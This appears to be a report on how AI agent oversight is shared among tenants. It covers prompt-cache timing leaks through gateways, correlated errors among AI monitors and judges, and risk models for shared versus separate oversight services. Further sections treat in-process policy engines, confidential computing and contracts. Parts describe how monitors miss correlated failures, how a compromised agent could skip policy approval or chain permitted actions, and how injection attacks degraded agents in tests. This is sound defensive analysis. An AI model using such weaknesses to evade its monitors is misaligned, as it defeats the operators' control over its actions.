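Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024, using only their own accounts. They compared reply times for new prompts with reply times for prompts whose opening another account had just sent. The prompts were long strings of random letters, so a match with a real customer's text was practically impossible. With 250 timings of each kind, they calculated the largest gap between the two sets:

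D = max over t of [F₁(t) − F₂(t)]

F₁(t) is the share of repeated openings that got a reply within t seconds, and F₂(t) is the same share for new prompts. If 80% of repeated openings got a reply within 0.3 seconds but only 30% of new prompts did, D would be at least 0.5. Without a cache, the two curves should be nearly the same. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if chance would produce a gap as large as the one they measured less than once in 100 million tests.

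Researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. Its chat model shared a cache only within an organisation. After hearing the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policy.

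The timing test can miss a cache. DeepSeek's replies included how much text came from its cache, but the test found no difference in timing. Gu and colleagues also couldn't reconstruct anyone's prompt. They could only check whether someone had sent a text that they themselves already had.

### Gateways undid some of the repair

OpenAI says that it doesn't share prompt caches between organisations. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says that Anthropic doesn't either, and that some platforms also separate caches between workspaces within an organisation, though Amazon Bedrock doesn't. But a gateway often sends all its customers' requests through its own account, so they look to the model provider like requests from one organisation.

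*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. All three kept accounts separate when customers used them directly, but showed some cache sharing when accessed through OpenRouter's shared keys. The hit rate between accounts was 100% for Groq and 4.8% for OpenAI. The OpenAI result is well below the paper's 50% threshold, but random text shouldn't match at all, so even a few hits are hard to explain without a shared cache. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own provider key.

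Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found that none of the five open-source gateways they studied, including LiteLLM, tied each customer to a separate provider key by default. When two customers shared a key, all five gateways let one detect the other's cached text, whether the provider was OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers mostly didn't need to measure response times, because providers report how much of each prompt came from the cache. On OpenRouter, they found cache hits between accounts for 12 of 28 popular models. One model showed none on the route they tested, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested.

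On one live service, they also recovered a sequence of eight words that they had planted. Each word came from a list of four, so there were only 65,536 possible sequences, and the experiment took 258 requests. They found no reliable way to recover arbitrary text from a live service. For now, the main risk is that someone confirms a guess, which is a much smaller problem than a stolen trace. MITRE's *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025) rates one such flaw, in popular software for running models, at 2.6 out of 10 for severity.

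Gateways can't always solve this by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI doesn't let customers create extra organisations themselves, so a gateway with 150 customers may have to make some of them share an account or workspace. OpenAI now suggests giving each customer a separate cache key, which it says helps prevent "cache-hit probing". That should help, although OpenAI presents the keys mainly as a way to track cache use. Other services also leave the separation to whoever sends the requests. At Weights & Biases, prompts with the same opening may reuse a cache on shared infrastructure unless the customer changes a setting, and vLLM offers a similar option.

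### What this means for a monitor model

Suppose the supplier's monitor model reads traces from both the bank and the airline through one account at a model provider. Each prompt starts with the supplier's instructions, which are the same for every tenant, followed by the trace, which may well begin with the standing instructions of the tenant's agent. If the cache doesn't separate tenants from the start of the trace onward, a quick verdict could confirm to one tenant that another tenant's agent uses a particular text.

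Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with a monitor model, so it remains an inference from the gateway tests. It also depends on whether tenants can observe the monitor's response time. They can if it approves each action live, but they learn almost nothing from a report sent the next morning. A hit would show whose text it was if there were only two tenants, but not if there were thousands.

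Several researchers have tried to hide the signal while keeping the savings. *Isonomy* (2026) proposes one design and tests how well direct probes can detect a cached text, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means always right. The results stayed within the range expected from noise. That range was narrow for texts of about 7,000 tokens, at 0.03 to 0.06, but reached 0.23 for texts of about 16,000, so the tests could have missed a modest leak of long texts.

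Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, prove that there is a limit to what any such design can achieve. Let ε be the largest advantage, on the same scale, that an observer can get from a single probe. If k other tenants have sent a text, and a tenant's benefit from the shared cache can vary over a range R, then:

average gain from others' text ≤ R × k × ε

If waiting times range over 10 seconds, four other tenants have sent the text, and the provider limits ε to 0.01, the airline's average wait can fall by at most 0.4 seconds. If ε is zero, the airline gains nothing from other tenants' text, and only the provider benefits. The proof covers tenants who stay within ordinary rate limits, and it assumes some things about how the other tenants behave. Sun and Xiao did not measure a deployed service. They advise keeping a separate cache for each group that shouldn't learn about the others.

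Separating most of the cache could be quite cheap for a monitoring supplier. Sun and colleagues modelled a cache that shares only public instructions and separates everything after them. This raised costs by 1.7–2.5%, whereas separating the instructions too made costs two to three times as high. They used ordinary chat conversations, so a monitor's figures would differ, but the method seems well suited to a monitor that puts the same long instructions before every trace.

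### Learning from one customer to protect another

If a fraudster's message manipulates the airline's agent at 9 am, and the supplier notices and updates its filter by 10, the same message will fail at the bank at 11. A bank that ran its own monitoring would probably have learned about the message only after it had manipulated the bank's own agent. This early warning is a benefit of sharing, and it requires the supplier to use what it saw at one customer to protect another.

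Security companies' terms can leave room for using one customer's data to protect others. CrowdStrike's *Software Terms of Use* exclude "Threat Actor Data or Execution Profile/Metric Data" from the definition of the user's data, so a promise about user data wouldn't cover either category. Older wording suggests the purpose. Under a 2024 copy of the terms for CrowdStrike's *FALCON PREVENT*, a home-use product, the company also used the data it collected to warn other customers of threats. A clause in Law Insider's *Falcon Platform Sample Clauses* allows a similar use if it doesn't identify the customer to others. CrowdStrike may have changed both since.

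Akamai's *Responsible use of AI in App & API Protector and related solutions* says the company doesn't train AI on customers' content but uses its own network data and threat data. Lakera, whose filter looks for attempts to manipulate AI models, said in 2025 that it used collected data to run its product, support customers and advance AI safety research. Customers could set the filter not to keep their prompts. Check Point now sells the filter, and its privacy datasheet covers only the cloud-hosted version (Check Point, 2026).

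CrowdStrike and Akamai both separate the customer's data from data about threats. That works fairly well for a malicious program, which isn't really the customer's property, but less well for a trace. If a complaint to the bank contains hidden instructions for the agent, the text is both an attack and a customer's letter, perhaps with an account number in it. The bank should get the supplier to state in writing which category a trace belongs to.

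Pooled learning can also reveal something about the tenant it learned from. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) raises this problem for a shared system that finds web pages for agents. If the system adjusts its rankings to suit one tenant's agents, other tenants may be able to tell what those agents work on. Rarely requested content also gets less attention, and once-useful pages may stay on top after they go out of date. These concerns are about a proposed web search design, and the paper doesn't report such a leak from a monitor. But a filter trained on raw traces could have the same problems.

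A supplier may also end up tuning its monitor to its largest customer. Suppose the airline's agents take 40,000 legitimate actions a day and the bank's take 1,000, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of each, or 800 at the airline and 20 at the bank. A new version wrongly flags 1% of the airline's actions (400) and 10% of the bank's (100). Total false alarms fall from 820 to 500, so the supplier can accurately report a large improvement even though the bank now has five times as many as before. Measuring the error rate separately for each tenant would reveal the bank's increase, which the overall rate hides.

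The bank should probably let the supplier pool what it learns about attacks, but not let it train on the bank's raw traces. A supplier can pass on a warning about a malicious web address or a new type of fraud without keeping the complaint that contained it. Such warnings may be less effective than a model trained on everything, but the bank can understand what it has agreed to.

### When one model judges everybody's agents

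If a single monitor model judges every tenant's agents, a harmful action it misses at a bank will probably get past it at an airline too. Tenants can't discover this by comparing verdicts, because the same model produces them all.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions both got wrong and measured how often they picked the same wrong answer.

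In the Helm set of 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models from Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. The gap may not mean that the models reason alike, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key would make good models look wrong together. Whatever the reason, a customer who relies on two models loses the benefit of the second whenever both make the same mistake.

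Models had more errors in common when they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In the Helm data, having the same maker added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added more than 5. A bank that replaces a mediocre second monitor with an excellent one may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors will match the first monitor's.

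Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A monitor could fail in this way if it shares a misunderstanding with the agent it judges.

Shared mistakes can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of them were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so shared errors don't explain the whole difference. Still, a customer whose writing style triggers a popular monitor could have trouble at the bank, the airline and every other company that uses it.

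### How much a second opinion is worth

Newer studies express the overlap as a number of independent judges. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth about:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. By the formula, the ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a higher correlation, and all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item in the whole test. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*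 (2026) tested ten copies of one model as forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

| Source | Panel | Average correlation | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges | 0.21 | 3.5 independent judges |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 independent judges |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 independent forecasters |

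The panels did different tasks, so the rows aren't a ranking. None of the panels monitored agents, so monitoring errors could overlap more or less than these did. But the studies all found the same pattern, and there is no obvious reason monitors would be an exception.

A second vendor may therefore not give the bank an independent opinion. The two vendors may rent the same underlying model, which the bank can find out by asking. Even if the models differ, their makers may have trained and tested them in similar ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary AI models with two specialised judges from different vendors, built on different base models. On six of seven sets of graded work, the second vendor's judge made errors that correlated with those of the ordinary models. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including overly literal reading and similar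 training, but its data can't separate them. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect disagreement among the human graders.

Two monitors can also fail together because they read the same trace. If the trace omits that an account is frozen, neither monitor can use that fact, however different their models are.

Before paying for a second monitor, the bank should test it on past cases with known answers, especially those the first monitor got wrong. The second monitor's overall accuracy matters less than how many of those mistakes it catches. A less accurate monitor could be the better purchase if it fails on different cases. The bank may also get more from a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as the fixed refund limit in its payment system.

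## Would separate oversight be safer, and what lies in between?

The bank could stop sharing oversight infrastructure with other tenants by running its own policy engine, gateway and trace store. It would no longer depend on a supplier to isolate it from the airline, but it would have to do the rest of the supplier's work itself.

### What a shared supplier does well

Monitoring an oversight service around the clock takes at least five engineers working in shifts. If each costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the bank pays $1 million a year for monitoring that a supplier with 100 customers could provide for $10,000 per customer. Most companies running their own service would settle for less monitoring. Specialists don't guarantee good results, though. WorkOS missed an intruder for five days, and three AI suppliers learned of their break-ins only when Dragos told them.

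A supplier can also use what it learns from an attack on the airline to protect the bank. But a bank with its own filter could get some of the same early warning by subscribing to a feed of malicious addresses and known tricks.

The clearest advantage of shared infrastructure is that the provider can repair it for every customer at once. When LangChain fixed the account-takeover flaw in LangSmith, customers of the hosted service had nothing to install. Miggo Security calls this a "double-edged sword" because those customers had also all been vulnerable at the same time. Companies that ran their own copies had to install a patch released on 20 December 2025, five days after the likely date of the cloud repair. An administrator who first heard of the flaw from LangChain's advisory on 7 January was exposed for about three weeks longer than the cloud customers.

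### Why a shared service is a richer target

Suppose that breaking into an oversight service costs a thief $200,000, and that each customer's keys and traces would sell for $20,000. The thief would lose money by attacking any one company's own service. A shared service with 100 customers would hold $2 million worth of keys and traces, so attacking it would be profitable even if breaking in cost several times as much. Sharing makes customers safer only if the supplier's defences more than offset this greater incentive to attack. Miggo Security describes LangSmith as a "high-value target" for much the same reason.

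The argument is weaker against attackers who don't choose their victims. The poisoned LiteLLM releases collected secrets from any computer that ran them, so a small company with its own copy was as exposed as a large one.

The other objection to sharing is that a failure at the supplier affects every customer at once. After a break-in, all the customers need new keys in the same week and may compete for the same few investigators. An attack that the supplier's monitor misses at one company may also work at the others.

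### Who argues for each side

Much of the public case for central control comes from companies that sell it. Microsoft argues that mature systems protect sensitive resources through "centralized, deterministic checks" rather than relying on each application to behave correctly. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* promoted a single place to set guardrails and confirm that a company's whole "fleet" of agents complies with them. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* includes endorsements from two large consultancies. Chad Thomas of IBM praises centralised controls for applying policies consistently, and Anand Srinivasan of KPMG says global guardrails reduce risk.

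These people mostly mean one set of rules for one company's agents. The bank can have that without sharing anything with the airline. IBM comes closer to shared oversight because it builds agents for many clients.

But Microsoft also argues, in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, that agent governance is "too important to be controlled by any single vendor", and it hopes to hand its own project to a foundation. Lorenze Jay of CrewAI, which makes software for building agents, wants guardrails that are "not tied to any single vendor". Both worry about depending on one company's product, which is a different problem from stolen keys. An open standard could even lead more companies to run the same engine, with the same bugs.

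None of these sources gives figures for how often shared or separate oversight fails. An example with invented numbers can't establish which is safer, but it does show what the answer depends on.

### One hundred customers, with and without sharing

Suppose 100 companies each run their own oversight service, and each service has a 2% chance of an intruder taking it over in a given year. On average, two companies a year suffer a loss. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of exactly k losses is:

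P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k companies out of 100. Adding up the results for ten or more losses gives about 0.000034, or 1 in 29,000. The chance of at least one loss each year is 87%, but a mass loss almost never happens.

Now suppose all 100 companies share one service with a 0.5% yearly chance of a takeover that would harm every customer. The average falls to half a loss a year (0.005 × 100), but all 100 companies would be harmed together, on average once every 200 years, with no losses in the other years.

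For its own protection, the bank should choose the shared service, which lowers its chance of a loss from 2% to 0.5%. It may not care much whether the airline suffers too. An insurer covering all 100 companies might prefer separate services. If it holds enough money to pay for nine losses, it would be ruined about once in 29,000 years with separate services and about once in 200 years with the shared one, which is a nearly 5% chance over a decade. A regulator worried about many banks failing to pay refunds in the same week would probably prefer separate services too.

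Money makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the yearly chance for a separate service and q the chance for the shared one. Say a joint loss costs m times as much as 100 losses in different years. The shared service is cheaper on average if:

q × m < p

With these numbers, the shared service costs less on average only if m is less than 4. If a single loss costs $1 million, separate services cost an average of $2 million a year. The shared service costs an average of $0.5 million a year if a joint loss costs $100 million, and $2 million a year if a joint loss costs $400 million. Above that, separate services cost less.

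In practice, m is hard to estimate. A shortage of investigators and a public loss of trust in agents would raise it, while needing only one investigation and one repair would lower it. An intruder may also harm only some of the customers within reach, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's mailboxes, and in that case the example overstates the risk of the shared service.

The 0.5% figure matters more and is the one a supplier's marketing is least likely to prove. If the richer target draws so many attackers that the shared service's chance reaches 3%, the average customer is worse off even before counting the extra harm of a joint loss. Customers also differ from the average. A large bank with an excellent security team might have only a 0.3% chance alone and would lose by sharing, while an airline with a 5% chance would gain a great deal.

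### When separate copies have the same flaw

The separate services looked good because their break-ins were independent. Companies that install the same software don't have that independence.

Suppose each company still has a 2% chance of a loss, but from two causes. Its own mistakes account for 1.4%. The other 0.6% comes from a 1% chance each year that attackers find a flaw in the common software and use it against 60 of the 100 copies before their owners install the patch. The average is still two losses a year, but the chance of ten or more rises from 1 in 29,000 to about 1 in 100, twice the chance with the shared service.

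| Arrangement | Average losses a year | Chance of any loss | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate services, independent | 2 | 87% | About 1 in 29,000 |
| 100 separate copies with a common flaw | 2 | 76% | About 1 in 100 |
| One shared service | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1 in 200 |

The joint loss is smaller here, around 60 companies instead of 100, and faster patching would shrink it further. Companies could also choose different software, but then fewer people would be looking for each product's flaws and fixing them.

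### Central rules with local enforcement

A company can get some of the benefits of both shared and separate oversight by taking its rules from a central source and enforcing them on its own machines. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, can work this way. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a central control plane publishes the rules and collects reports, while the toolkit runs alongside the agent and checks each tool call. Agents pick up new rules without restarting.

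*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes a policy engine, called Agent OS, that keeps no memory between requests. Each request carries the facts the engine needs, so a company can run as many copies as it likes without connecting them. The engine first compares an action with patterns the company has written. A classifier then tries to recognise dangerous aims however the agent words them. The engine can block an action, lower the agent's trust rating or ask people to decide. In one example, two people have to approve a deletion within 30 minutes.

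An engine with no memory can't mix up the bank's history with the airline's. It also can't add up a day's refunds, so something else must supply the total. In a related example that Microsoft (2026) gave in May, ten customer-service agents each stay within budget but together overspend. The toolkit has a separate component for such collective limits. All of the bank's agents would depend on it, though the bank could run it itself.

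The published delays are too small to bother someone waiting for a $40 refund. Microsoft says the rule check takes under 0.1 milliseconds, and that this is the entire delay for a single agent running in one process. Messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds longer, mostly for checking signatures and crossing the network. The core of the toolkit also works without an internet connection, so the agents would still be checked if the central supplier went down.

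Its main weakness is that the engine runs in the same process as the agent, so if someone takes over that process, the bank can no longer rely on the engine. The package page for *Agent OS* describes the engine as ordinary Python code in the agent's process and recommends containers for true isolation. That description is a better guide than the page's earlier phrase, "the only kernel-level governance layer", which suggests the strong protection that an operating system's core has.

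The bank can put the engine in a "sidecar", a separate container beside the agent's. This protects the engine better, but according to Microsoft's answers, the sidecar doesn't yet intercept tool calls by itself. The agent's software has to submit each call for approval, and a compromised agent might skip that step. The bank therefore still needs tools that refuse unapproved calls, or a network that blocks every other route to them. Chris McHenry of Aviatrix, which sells a firewall for this, calls the network "the one layer the agent doesn't control" in an endorsement of the Agent Control Specification. A firewall could block the agent from the payment system altogether, but unless it can read the requests, it can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $700 one.

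That specification is also the toolkit's next policy layer, now in public preview. Microsoft says the layer's reports record the decision, the rule and the time taken by default, but leave out prompts, tool inputs, model outputs and secrets. A central supplier could therefore learn that the bank's engine had blocked a refund without learning whose refund it was. This removes most of the exposure that comes with hosted traces, but the bank would lose some early warning because the supplier would lack most of what it needs to recognise a new kind of fraud.

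Local enforcement still applies bad rules. An intruder at the central source could send a looser rule to every customer, and staged release would only limit how many received it first. The bank could hold each new rule until one of its own employees approves it, but it would then get urgent bans later. Microsoft lists valid but overly permissive rules among the remaining risks, along with people who approve the wrong thing under time pressure. The toolkit also checks each action separately. If an agent may read the customer list and may post messages, it can post the list in a public channel, because no rule covers the two steps together.

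The bank also has to maintain the engine itself. With 50 agents, it may have 50 copies to configure and patch, and it no longer benefits from a single fix that quickly protects everyone, as LangSmith's cloud customers did.

### Small groups of tenants

A supplier can keep hosting the service but divide its customers among several copies. Suppose it splits the 100 companies into ten groups of ten, each with its own servers, keys and administrator accounts. If each copy has the same 0.5% chance of a takeover, the average loss stays at half a company a year. The chance that any company suffers a loss rises to about 5%, because there are now ten services to break into. But the chance of losing 20 or more companies in a year is only about 1 in 900, and losing all 100 becomes practically impossible.

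Grouping leaves the bank's own risk unchanged and mainly helps the insurer and the regulator, so the bank may not want to pay extra for it. The supplier may also defend ten copies less well than one. If each copy's chance of being compromised rose to 1%, average losses would double to one a year, still half the figure for separate services.

All of this assumes that the copies can't fail together, and cloud providers have got that wrong. Google's regional copies of Service Control all crashed on the same policy entry, and one kind of signing key could open Cosmos DB databases in every region. Microsoft's national clouds were better separated, and their separate signing keys probably stopped the actor tokens from working there. If a supplier says it uses groups, a customer should ask which credentials and updates still reach every group.

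The supplier also has to decide which customers to group together. A group of only banks could have rules and staff suited to banking, but it would be an obvious target for thieves, and one outage would stop refunds at ten banks. Mixing industries avoids these problems. It also means that when a storm next causes a surge in the airline's requests, a few unrelated companies slow down instead of all of them, although a small copy of the oversight system has less spare capacity to absorb the surge.

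### Encryption keys that the customer holds

A supplier can store the bank's traces while the bank keeps control of the key that unlocks them. Usually, the supplier encrypts each batch of traces with a data key, and the bank's key service encrypts that data key. To read a batch, the supplier asks the bank's key service to decrypt the data key. The bank can refuse, and its key service logs every request.

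Someone who steals a disk or a backup from the supplier then gets nothing readable. The bank also keeps its own log of the supplier's unlock requests, so it can notice if a supplier that normally unlocks 200 batches a day asks for 20,000 one night. The supplier would then be either running an unusually large report or losing the bank's data. Most of Storm-0558's victims had no comparable record of who was reading their mail.

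The supplier's software can still read whatever the bank lets it unlock, and an intruder who controls that software can make the same unlock requests. Data keys that the service has already unlocked keep working until the service discards them. The arrangement also does not protect copies that a supplier makes after decrypting the data, perhaps for testing.

In a stricter version, the bank encrypts the traces before sending them and never gives the supplier the means to decrypt them. Neither the supplier nor anyone who breaks into its systems can then read the traces, but the supplier also can't search them or grade the agent's work. A policy engine must read a refund's amount to compare it with the limit, and a gateway must use the real key to the payment system, so this version is suitable for little besides archiving.

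Neither version protects the rules from change. An intruder in the control plane could raise the bank's limit without reading its traces. Both versions also add a point of failure. If the bank's key service fails, the supplier can't open the traces, and if the bank permanently loses the key, nobody can.

### Logs that a second party keeps

An intruder who controls both the rules and the only log can change the rules and then delete the evidence from the log. The bank can guard against this by having a different company keep a second copy of the log. Monitoring companies already collect such records. Aparna Dhinakaran of Arize AI, another endorser of Microsoft's specification, says that every block and human approval reported under the specification goes to Arize and appears beside the trace of the same run.

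This is convenient for investigators, but it gives another supplier the bank's complaints and account histories. The bank could instead send only a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the entry, like the codes in Fatmi's hash chain. The bank should mix a random number into each entry first. Otherwise, because the number of plausible refunds is limited, someone could try them all until one produced the right code.

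If the policy engine sends the second company a code for its whole log once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries before anyone else has a record of them. Sending a code with every decision removes that delay but takes more computation and bandwidth.

An intruder inside the supplier's engine could still send the same false entry to both logs, so the second log should get its entries from the bank's own enforcement point or payment system.

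A second log can cut the time it takes to discover a $700 refund from months to a day, provided that someone compares the two logs. It doesn't stop the refund from going out. For most companies, the storage will be cheap, but they will let the comparisons lapse.

### Hiding the data from the operator

Confidential computing hides data from a machine's operator even while software is processing that data. The software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be slow and wasteful, because each takes about 18 seconds to start and one host can run only about 500 of them. Ordinary ones also don't cover the graphics processor, where the AI model runs.

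*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential machine and connects it to a graphics processor with similar protection. The machine has three levels of privilege. A small monitor at the top level sets the permissions. The policy engine and the software that manages the agents run at the middle level. The agents and the model service run at the lowest level, so a compromised agent can't reach the engine that checks it. Omega also keeps an encrypted log that reveals any change to old entries.

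Before sending anything, a customer asks for an attestation, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the software running inside, and compares that software with the versions it expects. Omega then returns each result with another report covering the model, the agent's code and the rules that applied. If someone had swapped the bank's rules for looser ones, this report wouldn't match what the bank expected. But the report arrives with the result, so the bank might discover the change just after paying the refund.

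The design is meant to keep each agent's data secret and unaltered even if the cloud operator or another tenant's agent is hostile. That is a stronger guarantee than any ordinary hosted service can offer. The team checked the attestation steps with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. The guarantee doesn't cover physical attacks, side channels (which reveal data indirectly, such as through timing), or denial of service, since an operator who can't read the machine's data can still switch the machine off.

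Omega slows agents only moderately. Each step of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which isolate programs less strictly. Omega was 5 to 20% faster than running every agent in its own confidential machine. A policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, roughly 400 times Microsoft's published figure for its toolkit, although the two tests covered different work. The model took about 1.67 seconds to respond, so the check added less than 2.5% to that time.

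Those measurements came from a prototype that didn't yet include the three hardware levels, which protect the policy engine from the agents. Bodea and colleagues separately measured the overhead of switching between levels and estimate that it would add at most 0.03%. That estimate of the speed is believable, but it doesn't show whether the separation holds. That separation would be much of the reason for the bank and the airline to use Omega.

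The team also tested the rules against five kinds of attack that try to mislead an agent. Without the rules, 90 to 100% of attempts succeeded. With them, none did, although stopping one kind still depended on the user refusing to confirm a suspicious action. The researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, so the result mostly shows that Omega enforces the rules it has, not that a bank would think of the right ones. The attacks also reduced accuracy even when the rules blocked them. The best of the three models chose the correct tool for 99% of ordinary requests, but under attack it did so for only 71.2% without the rules and 81% with them.

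A supplier running its oversight service this way could truthfully tell the bank that its machine operators can't read the traces. But the bank would still depend on whoever writes the software. It would have to either approve each new version before trusting the matching attestation, which slows urgent repairs, or accept every version the supplier signs, which returns much of the control to the supplier. If many tenants' agents run in one machine, a flaw in Omega's own management layer could also expose them all.

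### Choosing a combination

The bank can combine these options. For refunds, it should probably enforce the rules on its own machines, include its own bans in those rules and send the supplier reports without customer details. A second log of fingerprints would add little to the cost. Customer-held keys make sense for old traces that the bank rarely opens. Confidential computing looks promising for checks that must stay with a supplier, but the bank should wait for a test with the hardware separation switched on. A small company with two agents and no security staff may still be safer with a good shared service, preferably one that divides its customers into groups.

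| Design | Exposure | Unauthorised change | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared service | One break-in can reach every tenant's data | One break-in can change every tenant's rules | All tenants lose it together |
| A separate service for each company | Limited to one company, unless the copies have a common flaw | Limited in the same way | Limited to one company, which has to repair it alone |
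| Central rules, local enforcement | Low if reports leave out the content | A bad central rule can still spread, and an engine inside the agent's process is vulnerable | Local checks continue if the centre fails |
| Small groups of tenants | Limited to one group if keys are separate | Limited to one group if administrator accounts are separate | Limited to one group if updates are separate |
| Customer-held keys | Protects stored data, but not data in use | No protection | Adds another component that can fail |
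| Logs kept by a second party | Adds another holder of the data, unless it gets only fingerprints | Helps detect a change but doesn't prevent it | No protection |
| Confidential computing, as in Omega's design | Hides data from the machine's operator, except through physical or side-channel attacks | Keeps the operator from altering the rules unnoticed, but faulty software or rules still run | No protection |

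## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

Whichever combination the bank chooses, it will still depend on at least one supplier for work it can't see. If that supplier shows the bank's traces to the airline, the contract determines how much the supplier owes the bank, but not what the bank owes its own customers and regulators.

### Who secures what

Under the shared-responsibility model that cloud suppliers use, the supplier secures the service and the customer secures its own use of it. With a hosted policy engine, the supplier has to keep tenants apart, protect its service credentials and repair its software. The bank has to write its refund rules, choose its administrators and limit what each key can do.

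The failures of 2025 and 2026 fell on both sides of that line. No customer could have fixed the service credential at LangSmith, but AWS left customers to narrow the default roles in its AgentCore toolkit. AWS's position was weak because it chose the defaults and could have changed them for everyone at once. Customers may also have to act after a supplier's failure, such as by revoking the keys they had stored at Braintrust.

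The bank can check its own half fairly well. It can list its administrators, review its rules and request a refund that the engine should refuse. With the supplier's permission, it could open a second account and try to read the first account's traces from it. But it can't normally see the supplier's code, the reach of the supplier's internal credentials or a full log of staff access. Testing the boundary between accounts without permission may breach the contract and, in many countries, the law.

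### What a SOC 2 report covers

Suppliers usually offer a SOC 2 report instead of an inspection. An independent accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. The firm assesses the design of the controls on one date for a Type 1 report, and also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, for a Type 2 report. Type 2 is better to ask for because it includes those tests.

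The criteria require the supplier to control access to data, but they don't specify how to test separation between tenants. The supplier describes its own system and lists its controls, and the auditor tests the listed controls, often by sampling. If one control limits each customer to its own data, the auditor might inspect a setting or watch one account fail to open another's records. LangSmith would probably have passed that test in November 2025, because its ordinary functions kept tenants apart and the fault was in internal functions.

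The bank needs to read the report's scope carefully. A report on a period that ended in March can't cover a feature launched in June. The report may also exclude the cloud company that hosts the service, in which case the bank needs that company's report too. Most reports list controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate, such as closing former employees' accounts, and a bank that skips these has less protection than the report implies.

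A SOC 2 report is still worth having, because auditors are good at finding ordinary lapses. The intruder at Comet, for example, used an inactive account, and auditors routinely check for those. To check the separation between tenants, the bank should also ask for a summary of a penetration test in which the testers held two customer accounts and tried to get from one into the other.

### Liability, notice and audit rights

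AWS's and Microsoft's standard terms have long been similar on these points. For most claims, each company limits what it owes to roughly what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Each promises to report a security incident "without undue delay" but doesn't commit to a fixed number of hours. Each mainly offers auditors' reports in place of an inspection by the customer, though both agree to extra terms with banks. Terms change, so the bank should read the version it is about to sign.

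Suppose the bank pays $60,000 a year for its policy engine, and an intruder at the supplier loosens the refund rule. The bank then pays out $2 million in false refunds before anyone notices. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at 12 months of fees, the bank can recover at most $60,000 from the supplier, or 3% of the loss.

Sharing makes even that payment uncertain. If 100 customers each claim $60,000 after the same break-in, the supplier owes $6 million. A start-up with little cash and $5 million of insurance for the whole year couldn't pay everyone in full. The bank should therefore ask about the insurance limit for all claims combined, since the limit for a single claim is little help in judging whether a joint loss would be covered.

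A promise to notify customers quickly only helps if the supplier detects the break-in. Braintrust emailed its customers within a day, but the three AI suppliers that learned of their break-ins from Dragos could have promised notice within an hour and still told nobody for months.

Notice clauses commonly cover only actual unauthorised access, so a supplier that repairs an isolation failure and sees no sign of misuse may not have to tell its customers. The bank should ask for a clause that explicitly covers such failures.

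### What EU law requires of a bank

EU law sets some of these terms for banks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, governs how financial firms manage technology risk. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company that supplies these firms with technology services counts as a third-party provider. That includes a start-up that stores a bank's traces.

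The bank remains responsible for oversight even if it outsources the work, because Article 28 keeps a financial firm fully responsible for its obligations at all times. Article 29 also requires a firm that plans to outsource a critical or important function to consider whether it would depend too heavily on a supplier that is hard to replace.

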